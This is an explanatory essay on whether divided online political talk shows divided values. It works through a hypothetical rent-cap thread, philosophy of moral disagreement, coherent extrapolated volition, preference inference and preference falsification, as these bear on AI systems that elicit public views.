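# Whether fragmented online discourse implies fragmented values

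## What an online quarrel can and cannot show about values

Much political argument on the internet is *fragmented discourse*, meaning public talk split among groups that do not share sources, vocabulary or norms of argument. Arguing this way can make people seem to want different things, whether or not they do. Political scientists have long studied how divided publics are. Designers of AI systems have recently taken up the question too, because to build a system that serves a whole population, they need to know whether people in that population want any of the same things.

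Suppose a city plans to cap rents, and four people post under the news story. Ana supports the cap. She wants the city to have enough homes for people on ordinary wages, and she thinks a cap will not shrink the supply. Ben wants the same thing but opposes the cap because he expects landlords to sell their properties and builders to go elsewhere. Cara puts people who already rent in the city first, and she would support the cap whatever happened to supply. Dan supports it in public because his group does, and nobody in the thread knows what he thinks in private.

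Ana and Ben have a *factual disagreement*, a difference in beliefs about what is true, what causes what, or what will happen. Good evidence about the supply of homes ought to change one of their minds. Ben and Cara have a *value disagreement*, a difference in what people consider good or right, or in how they weigh it, that would remain even if they agreed on the facts. Cara can accept all of Ben's predictions about builders and still hold that a tenant of twenty years has a stronger claim than someone who has not yet moved to the city. Dan is *identity signalling*, which means stating a position to show that one belongs to a group or is loyal to it, whether or not one believes the position.

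The last part of that definition allows for Dan to be sincere. In *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, the philosopher Michael Hannon compares many voters to sports fans, who do not choose a team because it fits their view of basketball. But he notes that fans probably know they are cheering, while a partisan may mistake his own cheering for belief. Dan might secretly agree with Ben, believe every word he posts, or have no settled view about rents.

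People in the thread favor the cap by three to one. Cara and Ana both support it, but Cara's values differ from Ana's as much as from Ben's. The two women may never notice this disagreement unless the supply of homes starts to fall.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction in the 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their desires or plans cannot all be satisfied and someone wants the conflict resolved. His "disagreement in attitude" is broader than value disagreement, which is only the part that would remain if people agreed on the facts. Ana supports the cap and Ben opposes it, so they disagree in attitude, but only because they hold different beliefs about supply.

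Stevenson thought that moral arguments almost always mix the two. In his example of a wage dispute, the union wants higher pay and the company does not, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Online posts also bring in loyalty. A fifth person might write: "The shortage story is landlord propaganda, and I'd back the cap even if it were true, because people come before profits. Which side are you on?" This post combines a claim about supply, a ranking of interests and a demand for loyalty. A reader can identify each part but can't tell from the wording which one the writer's position rests on. She might abandon the cap if a shortage came, as Ana would, or if her friends abandoned it, as Dan would.

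In another of Stevenson's examples, an onlooker watches a chess expert open weakly against a novice. Either the expert thinks the move is strong or he wants to be kind, and the onlooker can't tell which from the move alone. Likewise, a post supporting rent control doesn't show whether it stems from a belief or an attitude. Stevenson added that beliefs and attitudes influence each other. For example, a drinker who wants one more beer persuades himself that the pub closes late, and employees turn against their chief executive once they learn what she earns. So Cara's concern for tenants may have made her quicker to doubt the forecasts of a shortage, and her doubts would then look like Ana's.

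### From fragmented talk to no common will

The argument under test is that because public discourse is fragmented, people's values are too, and so there is no common will for an AI to find.

In *From Public Square to Echo Chamber*, Pratap and Pathak (2025) move from divided conversation to divided values, much as the opening step does. They define discourse fragmentation as the division of public conversation into isolated sub-discourses that hinder meaningful dialogue. They selected Twitter posts by keyword and hashtag around events such as the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests, then drew graphs linking users who replied to, retweeted or had similar contact with one another. They describe the clusters in these graphs as "isolated moral communities". But the graphs record who interacts with whom, and the study did not measure what the users valued. Ana and Ben would fall into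 separate clusters if she followed tenants' groups and he followed economists, even though they want the same thing for the city.

Shared discourse does not imply shared values either. Ana and Cara might share a hashtag, a vocabulary and a list of trusted newspapers for years while ranking tenants and newcomers differently. Hannon argues that much political disagreement is only apparent. He adds that this does not mean there is more agreement than people thought, because two people who both call themselves pro-regulation may only be cheering for the same party.

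Writers on AI supply the other step, usually without mentioning social media. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, holds that human values and ideas of the good life are too diverse to fit one universal model. LaCroix (2026) gives a fuller argument in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that as the number of people whose values an AI system is supposed to serve grows, the set of specific preferences they all share shrinks until it is effectively empty. The values they do share, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to determine what a machine should do. He concludes that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any meaningful level of detail.

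This argument works well against the idea of a common will as a list of specific preferences that everybody shares. Ana, Ben and Cara plainly have no such list on rent control. But a weaker common will could be an option that each of them accepts for a different reason, or a way of deciding that each accepts even when the decision goes against them. For example, the city might cap rents for current tenants and exempt all new buildings. Cara would get her protection, and Ben might think that builders still had most of their reason to build, though whether he was right would be another factual question. Where a current tenant and a newcomer want the same flat, no exemption helps, and one of them has to lose. So value disagreement alone neither rules out a common will nor guarantees one. LaCroix himself turns from the impossible target to institutions in which people with conflicting values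 can negotiate.

### What an eliciting AI might do with the thread

An *eliciting AI* asks many people what they want, may inform them or help them reflect, and combines their answers. A system might do only one or two of these, and each treats the four people differently.

The simplest method is to ask people. *What 81,000 people* describes a large exercise of this sort. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and concerns for AI. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. Their answers describe Claude users, not the general public. If an interviewer like this asked our four only whether they wanted the cap, it would record three in favour and one against. It would count Ana's forecast, Cara's priorities and Dan's loyalty as three votes of the same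 kind.

A system that also informs people could change the count without changing anyone's values. Suppose it had evidence on supply strong enough to convince all four. If the evidence showed that supply would hold up, Ben would switch and everyone would support the cap. If it showed that a shortage was coming, Ana would switch, and she and Ben would disagree with Cara about what the city owes to whom. Dan's answer would depend on who was listening. *Residual disagreement* is the disagreement left when people accept the same facts and have no audience to please. How much of it appears on a given policy depends on the facts as well as on people's values. Ana and Cara have different values in both cases, but they would vote differently only if a shortage were coming.

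According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson held that scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that this can help with disagreements in attitude, but that people who agree completely on the facts may still be in conflict. Some AI theorists have hoped to resolve more of these conflicts by aiming at a person's *extrapolated volition*, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and able to think further.

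Combining may mean taking a vote, sorting answers into themes or drafting a statement for people to sign. Anthropic's interviewer does a mild version of this. Anthropic says the tool picks out themes across the interviews and researchers check them. More ambitious designs, such as the Habermas Machine that LaCroix mentions, try to approximate a structured democratic deliberation in which people raise, debate and revise competing views. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, or retreat to abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield. For example, all four people could sign the statement "Everyone deserves a secure home in a growing city," but the city council would learn nothing about the cap from it.

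The opposite mistake, treating a factual disagreement as a moral one, can also cause problems. An AI that took Ana and Ben for moral opponents would look for a compromise between them, when they need a decent study of the housing market.

### Dislike and distance

Insults in an online thread give information about *affective polarization*, which is dislike and distrust of the other side, but not about how far apart people's positions are. According to *Conceptualizing affective polarization* (Iyengar and Wagner, 2025), the dominant definition of affective polarization in political science is the gap between positive feelings towards one's own party and negative feelings towards other parties.

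*Conceptual Foundations of Affective Polarization* (Álvarez-González and Roige, 2026) describes how researchers measure affective polarization. They usually use a "feelings thermometer", on which people rate how warm or cold they feel towards members of each party. Someone who gives her own side 80 degrees and the other side 20 has a gap of 60, and a larger gap means she is more affectively polarized. Researchers also study behaviour by having people divide money between members of the two parties in economic games, or choose between two scholarship candidates with similar grades and different party loyalties.

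None of this requires party labels. *Affective polarization around issues* (2025) applies the idea to groups that form around an opinion, when members identify with people who share it and are hostile towards people who do not. Dan's group could be one of these, and a quarrel over rents could become heated even if nobody in the city mentions a party.

How much two people dislike each other need not match how far apart their values are. Cara and Ben might be friendly neighbours who will never agree about tenants. Ana and Ben might loathe each other while wanting exactly the same city, and facts could settle their argument about supply without reducing the loathing. Even disagreement on the issue is an unreliable guide to values, since Ana and Ben hold opposite positions on the cap.

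### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Stevenson's chess player suggests how a researcher might do better than the onlooker. The researcher could hold the expert's beliefs about the opening constant, change how much he wants to win, and see whether he still plays it, then hold his desire to win constant and change his beliefs. Philosophical argument and formal models can show what would follow from given beliefs, values and loyalties, but not how common each is among real people. Researchers can study that with several kinds of data, which differ in how much they let a researcher hold constant.

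| Evidence | What a researcher can measure with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Platform records | Who posts, how often, and which posts other people see | What silent readers think, and why anyone posted |
| Text analysis | Which facts, moral reasons and insults people put into words | Which of the stated reasons a position rests on |
| Surveys | What people report valuing, and what they suppose others value | Whether an answer reports a belief or shows loyalty |
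| Experiments with a reward for accuracy | How far stated beliefs change when a wrong answer costs something | What the same people would want if they knew more |
| Experiments that supply facts, on a page or in talk with an AI | Whether opinions on a policy move when beliefs do | Whether those who stay put do so from values or from distrust of the source |
| Deliberation and AI systems that collect public views | Whether people who disagree can settle on a statement or a policy | Whether the wording covers a conflict that will return |
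| Histories of long conflicts | Whether a dispute went on after both sides accepted the main facts | How typical that dispute was |

Text is the most plentiful of these and the easiest to read too much into. In *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects*, Hodel and West (2025) count values, identity, factual beliefs and ways of judging evidence among the sources of disagreement. They measured disagreement in letters to *The New York Times* by averaging the negative sentiment of about 1,000 letters a year, using a dictionary of emotionally loaded words, and they call the result a rough estimate. It would be very rough for the rent thread, because Ben and Cara would get equal scores if their posts were equally bitter, and Dan could raise the average by being rude in defence of something he does not believe.

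Identity signalling also affects surveys. In *expressive responding*, people misreport their beliefs to show loyalty, as Dan could by ticking a box. Paying him for correct answers may get him to stop, at least on questions that have a correct answer. "Should sitting tenants come first?" doesn't have one, so this method can correct reports of fact much better than reports of value.

Researchers therefore have to estimate value disagreement by supplying facts, removing the audience as far as possible, and looking at what disagreement remains. This will often overestimate it, because Ana may accept the study on supply and still hold some other belief that Ben does not share, perhaps about how landlords treat tenants. It can also underestimate it, if people go along with whoever is supplying the facts and return to their old opinions a week later.

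## Philosophical arguments about whether informed people would agree

In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. He argued that shared beliefs end a disagreement in attitude only as far as the attitudes depend on those beliefs. A child's wish to touch a live coal, for example, depends on his not knowing that it will burn him. A good study of supply could therefore end Ana's quarrel with Ben, but not Cara's.

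In Stevenson's wage dispute, the company might point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union would call this irrelevant even if true, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude. If the company then agreed to the raise while still disputing the cost of living, the argument would be over, at least for the time being. This suggests a simple test for the rent thread: ask each person what finding would change their mind. Cara would not name any finding about supply. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds, so one would need to compare their answers with what they do when they learn of the finding.

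Stevenson declined to guess how often shared beliefs would lead to shared attitudes. When they did not, he thought the cause might be temperament, early training or social status. He considered the hope that science will settle every dispute about values a useful working assumption, because it keeps people looking for differences in belief, but he saw no evidence that science was likely to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also admitted that moral differences between generations might come from different beliefs about consequences.

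### Coherent extrapolated volition

Forty years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, but says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was.

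This case is easy because the informed Fred differs from the real one in a single belief. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what he would want a powerful AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He would probably write different programs in different possible futures.

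Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what people would wish if they *knew more*, *thought faster*, were *more the people they wished they were*, and had *grown up farther together*. With more knowledge, Fred would choose box B. With faster thinking, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way. The third condition applies if, for example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Under the fourth condition, the AI should model people influencing one another rather than each person in isolation.

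More knowledge would change Cara's ranking of tenants and newcomers only if the ranking rested on a mistake, but years of growing up with Ben could change it even if it did not. If the two then agreed, that would show that they could come to share values, not that they share them now. This may be enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, but it leaves open how much of today's conflict is about values.

An AI could not look up anyone's volition, so it would have to predict it. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the prediction:

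- *Spread* is unpredictability. Perhaps the AI can say only that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is today. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

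Another difficulty is that partisans who are only cheering for their side, as Hannon describes them, may have no wish about the policy to extrapolate.

The AI would then look for *coherence*, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, provided those wishes are neither muddled nor spread out and others don't strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

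Yudkowsky requires less agreement for the AI to forbid one narrow outcome than to steer people into one, because forbidding it leaves nearly every other future open, while steering closes off nearly all the others. He also gives distant, uncertain predictions more weight as reasons to forbid something than as reasons to bring it about. In his example, an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the rent thread, all four people might agree that the city must not demolish occupied homes and leave the tenants on the street long before they agreed on a rent cap. In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had come to see these rules as suited to a later society. He feared that if the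 AI's starting procedure required too much agreement, people could never replace it with a better one.

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. If its wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, he says the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. He would allow a few adjustments to the procedure, such as extrapolating further, but not a long search for a version that produces agreement.

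Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, is more confident. It says the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's wishes don't agree, such as pizza toppings. If their wishes agreed on nothing, not even on not being killed by a runaway machine, the designers have probably defined volition badly and should reconsider the definition. This is sensible engineering advice, but if designers blame every failure on the definition, finding agreement on a later attempt is weak evidence that people agreed all along.

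Counting how strongly people care, as well as how many do, can protect minorities. Arbital gives the example that people who care about animals could prevail if almost nobody else strongly wanted to hurt animals. A 2023 note, crediting Thomas Cederborg, describes a danger in one way of doing this. Suppose people bargain over the future, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. One percent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Score the best future at +1 and hell at −100. For everyone else, failed talks then have an expected value of at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The one percent could therefore demand nearly everything in return for a deal. Under this rule, disagreement with a tiny group could matter more than all the agreement among the rest.

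### The case for convergence and Forethought's reply

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove much disagreement, because some of it comes from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate one another cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wished everyone well, reinforce each other. This comparison assumes that people who wish others well will favor the same policy. Ana and Cara both wish tenants and newcomers well, but they could still disagree over a single vacant flat.

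Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out the case for convergence before arguing against it. People with very different outlooks want health, wealth and autonomy. Much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. For example, two people may disagree on legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes, as well as reasoning errors that people would recognise once shown them. A further argument is that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries and seem to be converging.

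The euthanasia example is stronger evidence the more disputes there are like it. Experiments that give people facts can help to count those disputes.

Forethought replies that many shared goods are only means to other ends. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favour good health. But if technology let each of them pursue their ideal to the limit, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life. Both might still put curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty at the top of their lists of improvements, and differ only much further down.

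This reply is a strong argument against expecting the kind of convergence Forethought has in mind, in which most people with power come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. Forethought also argues that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value, so even small differences matter. An AI eliciting people's views on a rent cap needs much less agreement. Ana and Ben can agree on building homes without agreeing on what ultimately makes life good. Their agreement is more likely to break down when scarcity forces a choice, so a researcher would learn more by asking people to choose between two goods they all value than by asking whether they approve of both.

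Forethought argues that conformity also makes people look more alike than they are. People who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that his followers should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure first changed what Mormons did and seems eventually to have changed what they believed, which suggests that conformity can both hide disagreement and reduce it. Asking people privately, especially after the pressure has lifted, would help to show which has happened in a given case.

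In the reply, Forethought pictures moral reflection as an at least partly random walk. People today have done little of it, so they are like two walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together. If the two walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. If every step had length *s* and a random direction, the mean squared distance between two independent walkers after *n* steps would be 2*ns*², which grows without limit as *n* increases.

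But if some common influence kept pulling both walkers back towards the same place, the distance between them would level off. Good arguments might have this effect, and so might growing up together, though agreement that came from growing up together could again be conformity. The walk therefore shows what would happen without such an influence, but not whether one exists. Researchers could measure how far apart people's views are after an hour, a month and a year of reflection, with some people reflecting alone and others together. Nobody could run such a study for the millions of simulated years that Forethought imagines, and results from one year might not hold over that long a period.

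Forethought's main argument considers two views of morality. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, people may all learn those facts, find them alien and decline to act on them. If no such facts exist, people who have corrected all their mistakes must still decide how to settle conflicts among their own preferences, how much to trust intuition, and how far reflection may take them from where they started. Two people can make these choices differently without either being mistaken. Some people may not want the results of reflection at all. In Forethought's example, a person buying his partner a birthday present suspects that years of ethical thought would persuade him to treat his partner's interests like anyone else's, but he might buy the present anyway.

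Forethought still considers a mixture of partial convergence and bargaining the most likely route to a very good future, so it isn't pessimistic about people with different values living together. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both would think the world had improved.

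### Disagreements that no mistake explains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces one version of the argument from disagreement to the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that some people call good what others call bad and concluded that nothing is either by nature. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias offered a tentative empirical version against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. They argued that some moral disagreements are *fundamental*, meaning that they persist even among people who know all the relevant facts and reason well. If so, moral disputes are unlike scientific ones, which better evidence should eventually resolve.

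One of Doris and Plakias's main cases comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied "cultures of honor", where a man is expected to answer an insult, if necessary with violence. According to *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014), Nisbett and Cohen suggested that honour norms deter attackers by giving men a reputation for hitting back. That explanation creates a problem for Doris and Plakias. If people approved of retaliation only because they thought it deterred attackers, evidence about deterrence could change their minds, as evidence about supply could change Ana's. But the origin of a norm need not be the reason anyone holds it now. A man may feel bound to answer an insult even where the police protect him well.

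*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the deterrence theory and treats honour as a system of rules for competing over prestige. The paper acknowledges that this deepens the gap between honour cultures and liberal ones, but concludes that honour's lasting appeal points to pluralism, the view that there is more than one genuine value, and not to the absence of moral facts. This conclusion matters more to the philosophical debate over realism than to an AI consulting the public, because well-informed people may still weigh honour and peace differently even if both are genuine goods.

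Some realists reply that the disputants agree about moral values. C. D. Meyers defended this reply in 2013, but *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, argues that it fails. This dispute could go on for a long time, because realists can always suggest a hidden factual error and their opponents can always deny that it would make a difference. A survey that finds different attitudes to insults in two regions will not settle it. A better study would first establish what people in each region believe about deterrence, the police and the insulter's intentions, then compare people whose beliefs match. Researchers could also ask participants whether retaliation would still be right if it deterred nobody. Histories of long conflicts would help too.

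### Whether a fully informed self exists

The arguments so far depend on each person having one informed self whose wishes somebody could in principle discover. Philosophers have discussed this idea as the full-information account of a person's good. Norlin (1995) explains it through an "Ideal Advisor", a version of you who fully understands, in imagination as well as intellect, the different lives you might lead. On this account, your good is roughly what this advisor would want for you.

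David Sobel objected in 1994 that people value things as they do partly because of the limitations such accounts remove. A woman who has spent her whole life in one village might love it partly because she has never known anywhere else. Her advisor, who has vividly imagined a hundred other lives, knows more about the village's place in the world but may no longer be able to love it in the same way. It is unclear why the advisor's lukewarm opinion should count as the truth about what she wants.

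Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice would make someone a different person with different values, so Rosati asks which of these people should compare the lives. Rosati also argues that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. As Beaulieu explains this argument in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a similar answer, since it extrapolates Fred's wish to stop hating as well as his hatred. This helps with Fred, who knows which of his motives he rejects, but it helps less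 with someone who has no settled ideal and would acquire one only by choosing a life.

These objections grow stronger the further an extrapolation moves from a person's current wishes. We can say that Fred wants box B without a theory of the self, and Ana would still recognise herself after reading a study of housing supply. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence from this rule, but the exemption does not obviously extend to a present-day AI that elicits people's views.

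Experiments can test part of the problem. Researchers could give similar groups the same facts and arguments in different orders and see whether they settle on the same views. If the order made a lasting difference, there might be several answers to what one person would want if informed. Researchers could also predict what someone would think after reflection, explain the prediction to her, and record whether she accepts it. Her acceptance would be some evidence of the authority that Rosati doubts, though she might accept the prediction only because the explanation was persuasive.

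Even if each person had a single informed self, someone would have to decide how to combine those selves' views. Stevenson considered defining "good" as what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. He called this "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition", because an aristocrat could agree about what most people would approve of and still deny that their approval had anything to do with goodness. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he writes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

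Arbital suggests that people who disagree about outcomes may be able to agree on the procedure. It compares them to two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass but trust the same experimental method. However, the physicists are trying to measure the same quantity, while Ben and Cara may expect their informed selves to differ. Arbital also acknowledges that agreement is easier to get before anyone has seen the result. Researchers could ask people to commit to a procedure in advance, show them what it recommends, and count how many on the losing side still accept it.

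## A formal model of beliefs, values and loyalty

The rent thread is simple enough to put into numbers. Suppose each person judges the cap by this score:

*private score = 4 × T − 10 × F × p*

*T* is the weight a person gives to sitting tenants, *F* is the weight she gives to future renters, and *p* is how likely she thinks it is that the cap will shrink the supply of homes. The 4 is how much the cap helps tenants, and the 10 is how much a shortage hurts future renters. A positive score means she supports the cap. *T* and *F* express her values, while *p* is a factual belief. All the numbers are invented, so they illustrate what follows from the assumptions but are not evidence of what real people think.

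Ana gives both groups a weight of 1 and puts the chance of a shortage at 0.2, so she scores 4 − 2 = +2. Ben has the same weights but puts the chance at 0.8, so he scores 4 − 8 = −4. Cara agrees with Ben's forecast but gives sitting tenants a weight of 3, so she scores 12 − 8 = +4. Dan has Ben's weights and forecast, so his private score is also −4. In public, his group's approval adds 6 points, raising his score to +2.

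| | In the thread | Everyone believes 0.8 | No audience | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −4 | +2 | −4 |
| Ben | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Cara | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Dan | +2 | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| For and against | 3–1 | 2–2 | 2–2 | 1–3 |

Ana changes sides if everyone comes to believe 0.8, and Dan changes sides if the audience disappears instead. Either change splits the thread evenly, but with different people on each side, so you could not tell them apart from a poll that reported only totals. If both changes happen, the thread goes from three to one in favour to three to one against, and only Cara is still on the opposite side from Ben.

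The private score is positive when *p* is less than 0.4 × *T*/*F*. Ana, Ben and Dan therefore privately support the cap if they think the chance of a shortage is below 0.4. Cara's threshold is 1.2, and a probability can't exceed 1, so no forecast about supply could change her mind.

Ana and Cara are only 2 points apart in private, because Cara's extra concern for tenants adds 8 points and her gloomier forecast takes away 6. Ana and Ben, who want the same things, are 6 points apart.

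Often there is no single answer to how much of a conflict is factual. For example, Faye gives tenants a weight of 1 and future renters a weight of 2, and puts the chance of a shortage at 0.2. Her score is 4 − 4 = 0, which is 4 points above Ben's. If she adopts Ben's forecast first, her score falls by 12, and adopting his weights then raises it by 8. If she adopts his weights first, her score rises by 2, and adopting his forecast then lowers it by 6. The forecast accounts for 12 points or 6 depending on the order, so anyone who puts a percentage on the factual part of a conflict has to choose a convention.

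### Why a stance does not reveal values

Even if a reader of the thread could see Cara's exact score of +4, they would have only one number from which to work out three unknowns, or four if approval plays a part. Eve, who gives both groups a weight of 1 and is certain that supply will hold up, also scores 4 − 0 = +4, but she would drop the cap in a shortage, while Cara would keep it.

Economists have the same problem when they infer what people want from what they choose. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski imagines some proposers who want only to maximise their own payoff and others who maximise the product of the two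 payoffs, and so care equally about both players. He gives each kind three possible beliefs about which offers a responder would accept. With $12 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from one half to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to $6 | $6 | $6 |
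| Rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six offer half. A selfish proposer with the most pessimistic belief expects to make $9 × 0.25 = $2.25 by offering $3 and $6 × 0.5 = $3 by offering $6, so he offers half because he fears a refusal.

According to Manski, economists have usually dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. In the rent thread, that assumption would lead a researcher to mistake Ana's belief for a value. If the true chance of a shortage is 0.8 and the researcher assumes that Ana knows it, then 4*T* − 8 = 2 and *T* = 2.5. Ana would seem to care two and a half times as much about sitting tenants as about future renters, though she gives them equal weight. Manski describes a similar error in research on education. If young people ignore their own ability when estimating what schooling will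 earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns.

Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities. Cara would answer 0.8 and Eve would answer 0, which tells them apart. This may not work on Dan, who could give an optimistic forecast to match his public stance.

Manski's examples assume that people choose whatever they expect to serve them best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if an AI knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, Ben could have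 weights of −1 and −1, meaning that he wants both groups to suffer, and always do the opposite of what he wants. His score would be −4 + 8 = +4, so he would want the cap and, as we observe, oppose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations, such as that a person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, are about as short as any can be. They also argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible explanation is longer than these because it has to specify a person's biases in detail.

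People still interpret one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions* about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. The scoring model includes several, such as the assumption that people support what they score above zero. Few would object to ruling out the interpretation that Ben wants everyone to suffer, but Cara's case is harder. One designer of an eliciting AI might treat her extra weight on sitting tenants as a value, while another might call it a bias towards people she can see and correct it before counting her answer. We could not decide between these views from any record of Cara's behaviour, even in experiments, without a further assumption.

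### Preference falsification and the approval term

The 6 points that Dan gets from his group are a simplified version of an idea from the economist Timur Kuran. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran tried to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. The next spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest.

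Kuran's explanation is *preference falsification*, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person holds in private. He takes the private preference as given and identifies it with the position the person would take in a secret ballot. Someone with private preference *x* chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

*R(y) + N(y | x)*

*R* is the benefit of a reputation for holding *y*. *N* is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves further from *x*. Kuran leaves out the benefit of the policy itself because one ordinary person has almost no influence on who governs. Dan's post is equally unlikely to decide the rent cap, so he loses little by posting to win approval.

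In the rent model, the 6 is the extra approval Dan gets for supporting the cap rather than opposing it. His private score of −4 also sets the penalty for being insincere, at 4 points. If the extra approval were worth less than 4, he would openly oppose the cap. Someone with a private score of −8 would oppose it despite the 6 points of extra approval for supporting it. In Kuran's model, the penalty also grows with the strength of the private view, and he uses this to explain why the Shah's most committed supporters stayed with him longest.

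Preference falsification is narrower than identity signalling. If Dan privately scored the cap at +2 and posted to please his group, he would be signalling without falsifying anything. An action also does not always reveal the preference it seems to express. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He prefers to riot, but perhaps only because he thinks staying on the sidelines is dangerous.

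In Kuran's 1989 model, the reward for supporting a side grows with the share of people who publicly support it. Suppose Dan gets 3 points for each other supporter in the thread instead of a fixed 6, so Ana and Cara together give him 6. If a study then persuades Ana to change sides, Dan gets only 3 points, his public score falls to −1, and he changes sides too. An observer would think the study had convinced him, although he believed its conclusion all along.

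The same thing can happen to a whole country. In one of Kuran's worked examples, nobody publicly opposes the government, and this remains stable as long as people expect the opposition's share of support, weighted by influence, to stay below 20%. Once they expect more, some people switch, which encourages others, and eventually everyone publicly sides with the opposition, even if nobody's private preference has changed.

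### Three ways to separate the parts

If the scoring model is roughly right, a researcher can separate beliefs, values and loyalty by changing one thing at a time.

She can *vary the information* by telling randomly chosen people something about supply and comparing their views with those of people who were not told. This distinguishes Ana from Cara and Dan, but it does not separate values from loyalty, because Cara and Dan both keep supporting the cap in public. A loyalist with weights of 1 and 1 and approval worth 8 points would have a public score of 12 − 10*p*, the same as Cara's for every forecast.

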